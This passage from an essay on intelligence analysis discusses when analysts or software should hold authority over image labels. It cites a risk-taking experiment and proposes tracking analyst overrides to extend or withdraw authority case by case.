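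Those two roles can belong to different people. The head of an imagery unit can use error rates to decide that software may label railcars without review but that an analyst must confirm every bomber. She can then answer for that policy. An analyst who signs 500 labels a day without time to check them is only formally answerable for them. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) describes a human-centric approach as one that makes technology work for people, rather than the other way round. Having analysts sign labels just to satisfy a rule about human control would not fit that description.

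Authority may also change what people decide. In an experiment on risky economic decisions, described by Zhu and colleagues, Xiong, Wang and Ma compared teams led by a person with teams in which person and machine had equal authority. The people in charge took more risks and kept taking them after failures. Equal teams made fewer aggressive choices, but some of their joint choices were too cautious. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a feeling of control encourages people to take risks. If the same happened in intelligence work, putting the analyst in charge could make her judgements bolder without improving them.

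#### Testing who should overrule whom

The case for human control is strongest for the overall assessment. Whether the neighbour is preparing for war is an open question with few precedents, and the relevant evidence may include things no program has processed. The case is much weaker for routine labelling repeated a thousand times a day.

Between those extremes, an agency can record each time an analyst overrules the software, along with her reason, and check whether she was right once the correct answer is known. If there are only two possible labels and both kinds of error are equally harmful, letting her overrule the software improves accuracy when she is right in more than half of the cases where she does so. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the software should also challenge the analyst, for example by identifying information that her judgement leaves out. The agency can score those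 challenges in the same way, and extend or withdraw the authority of the analyst or the software for one type of case at a time.
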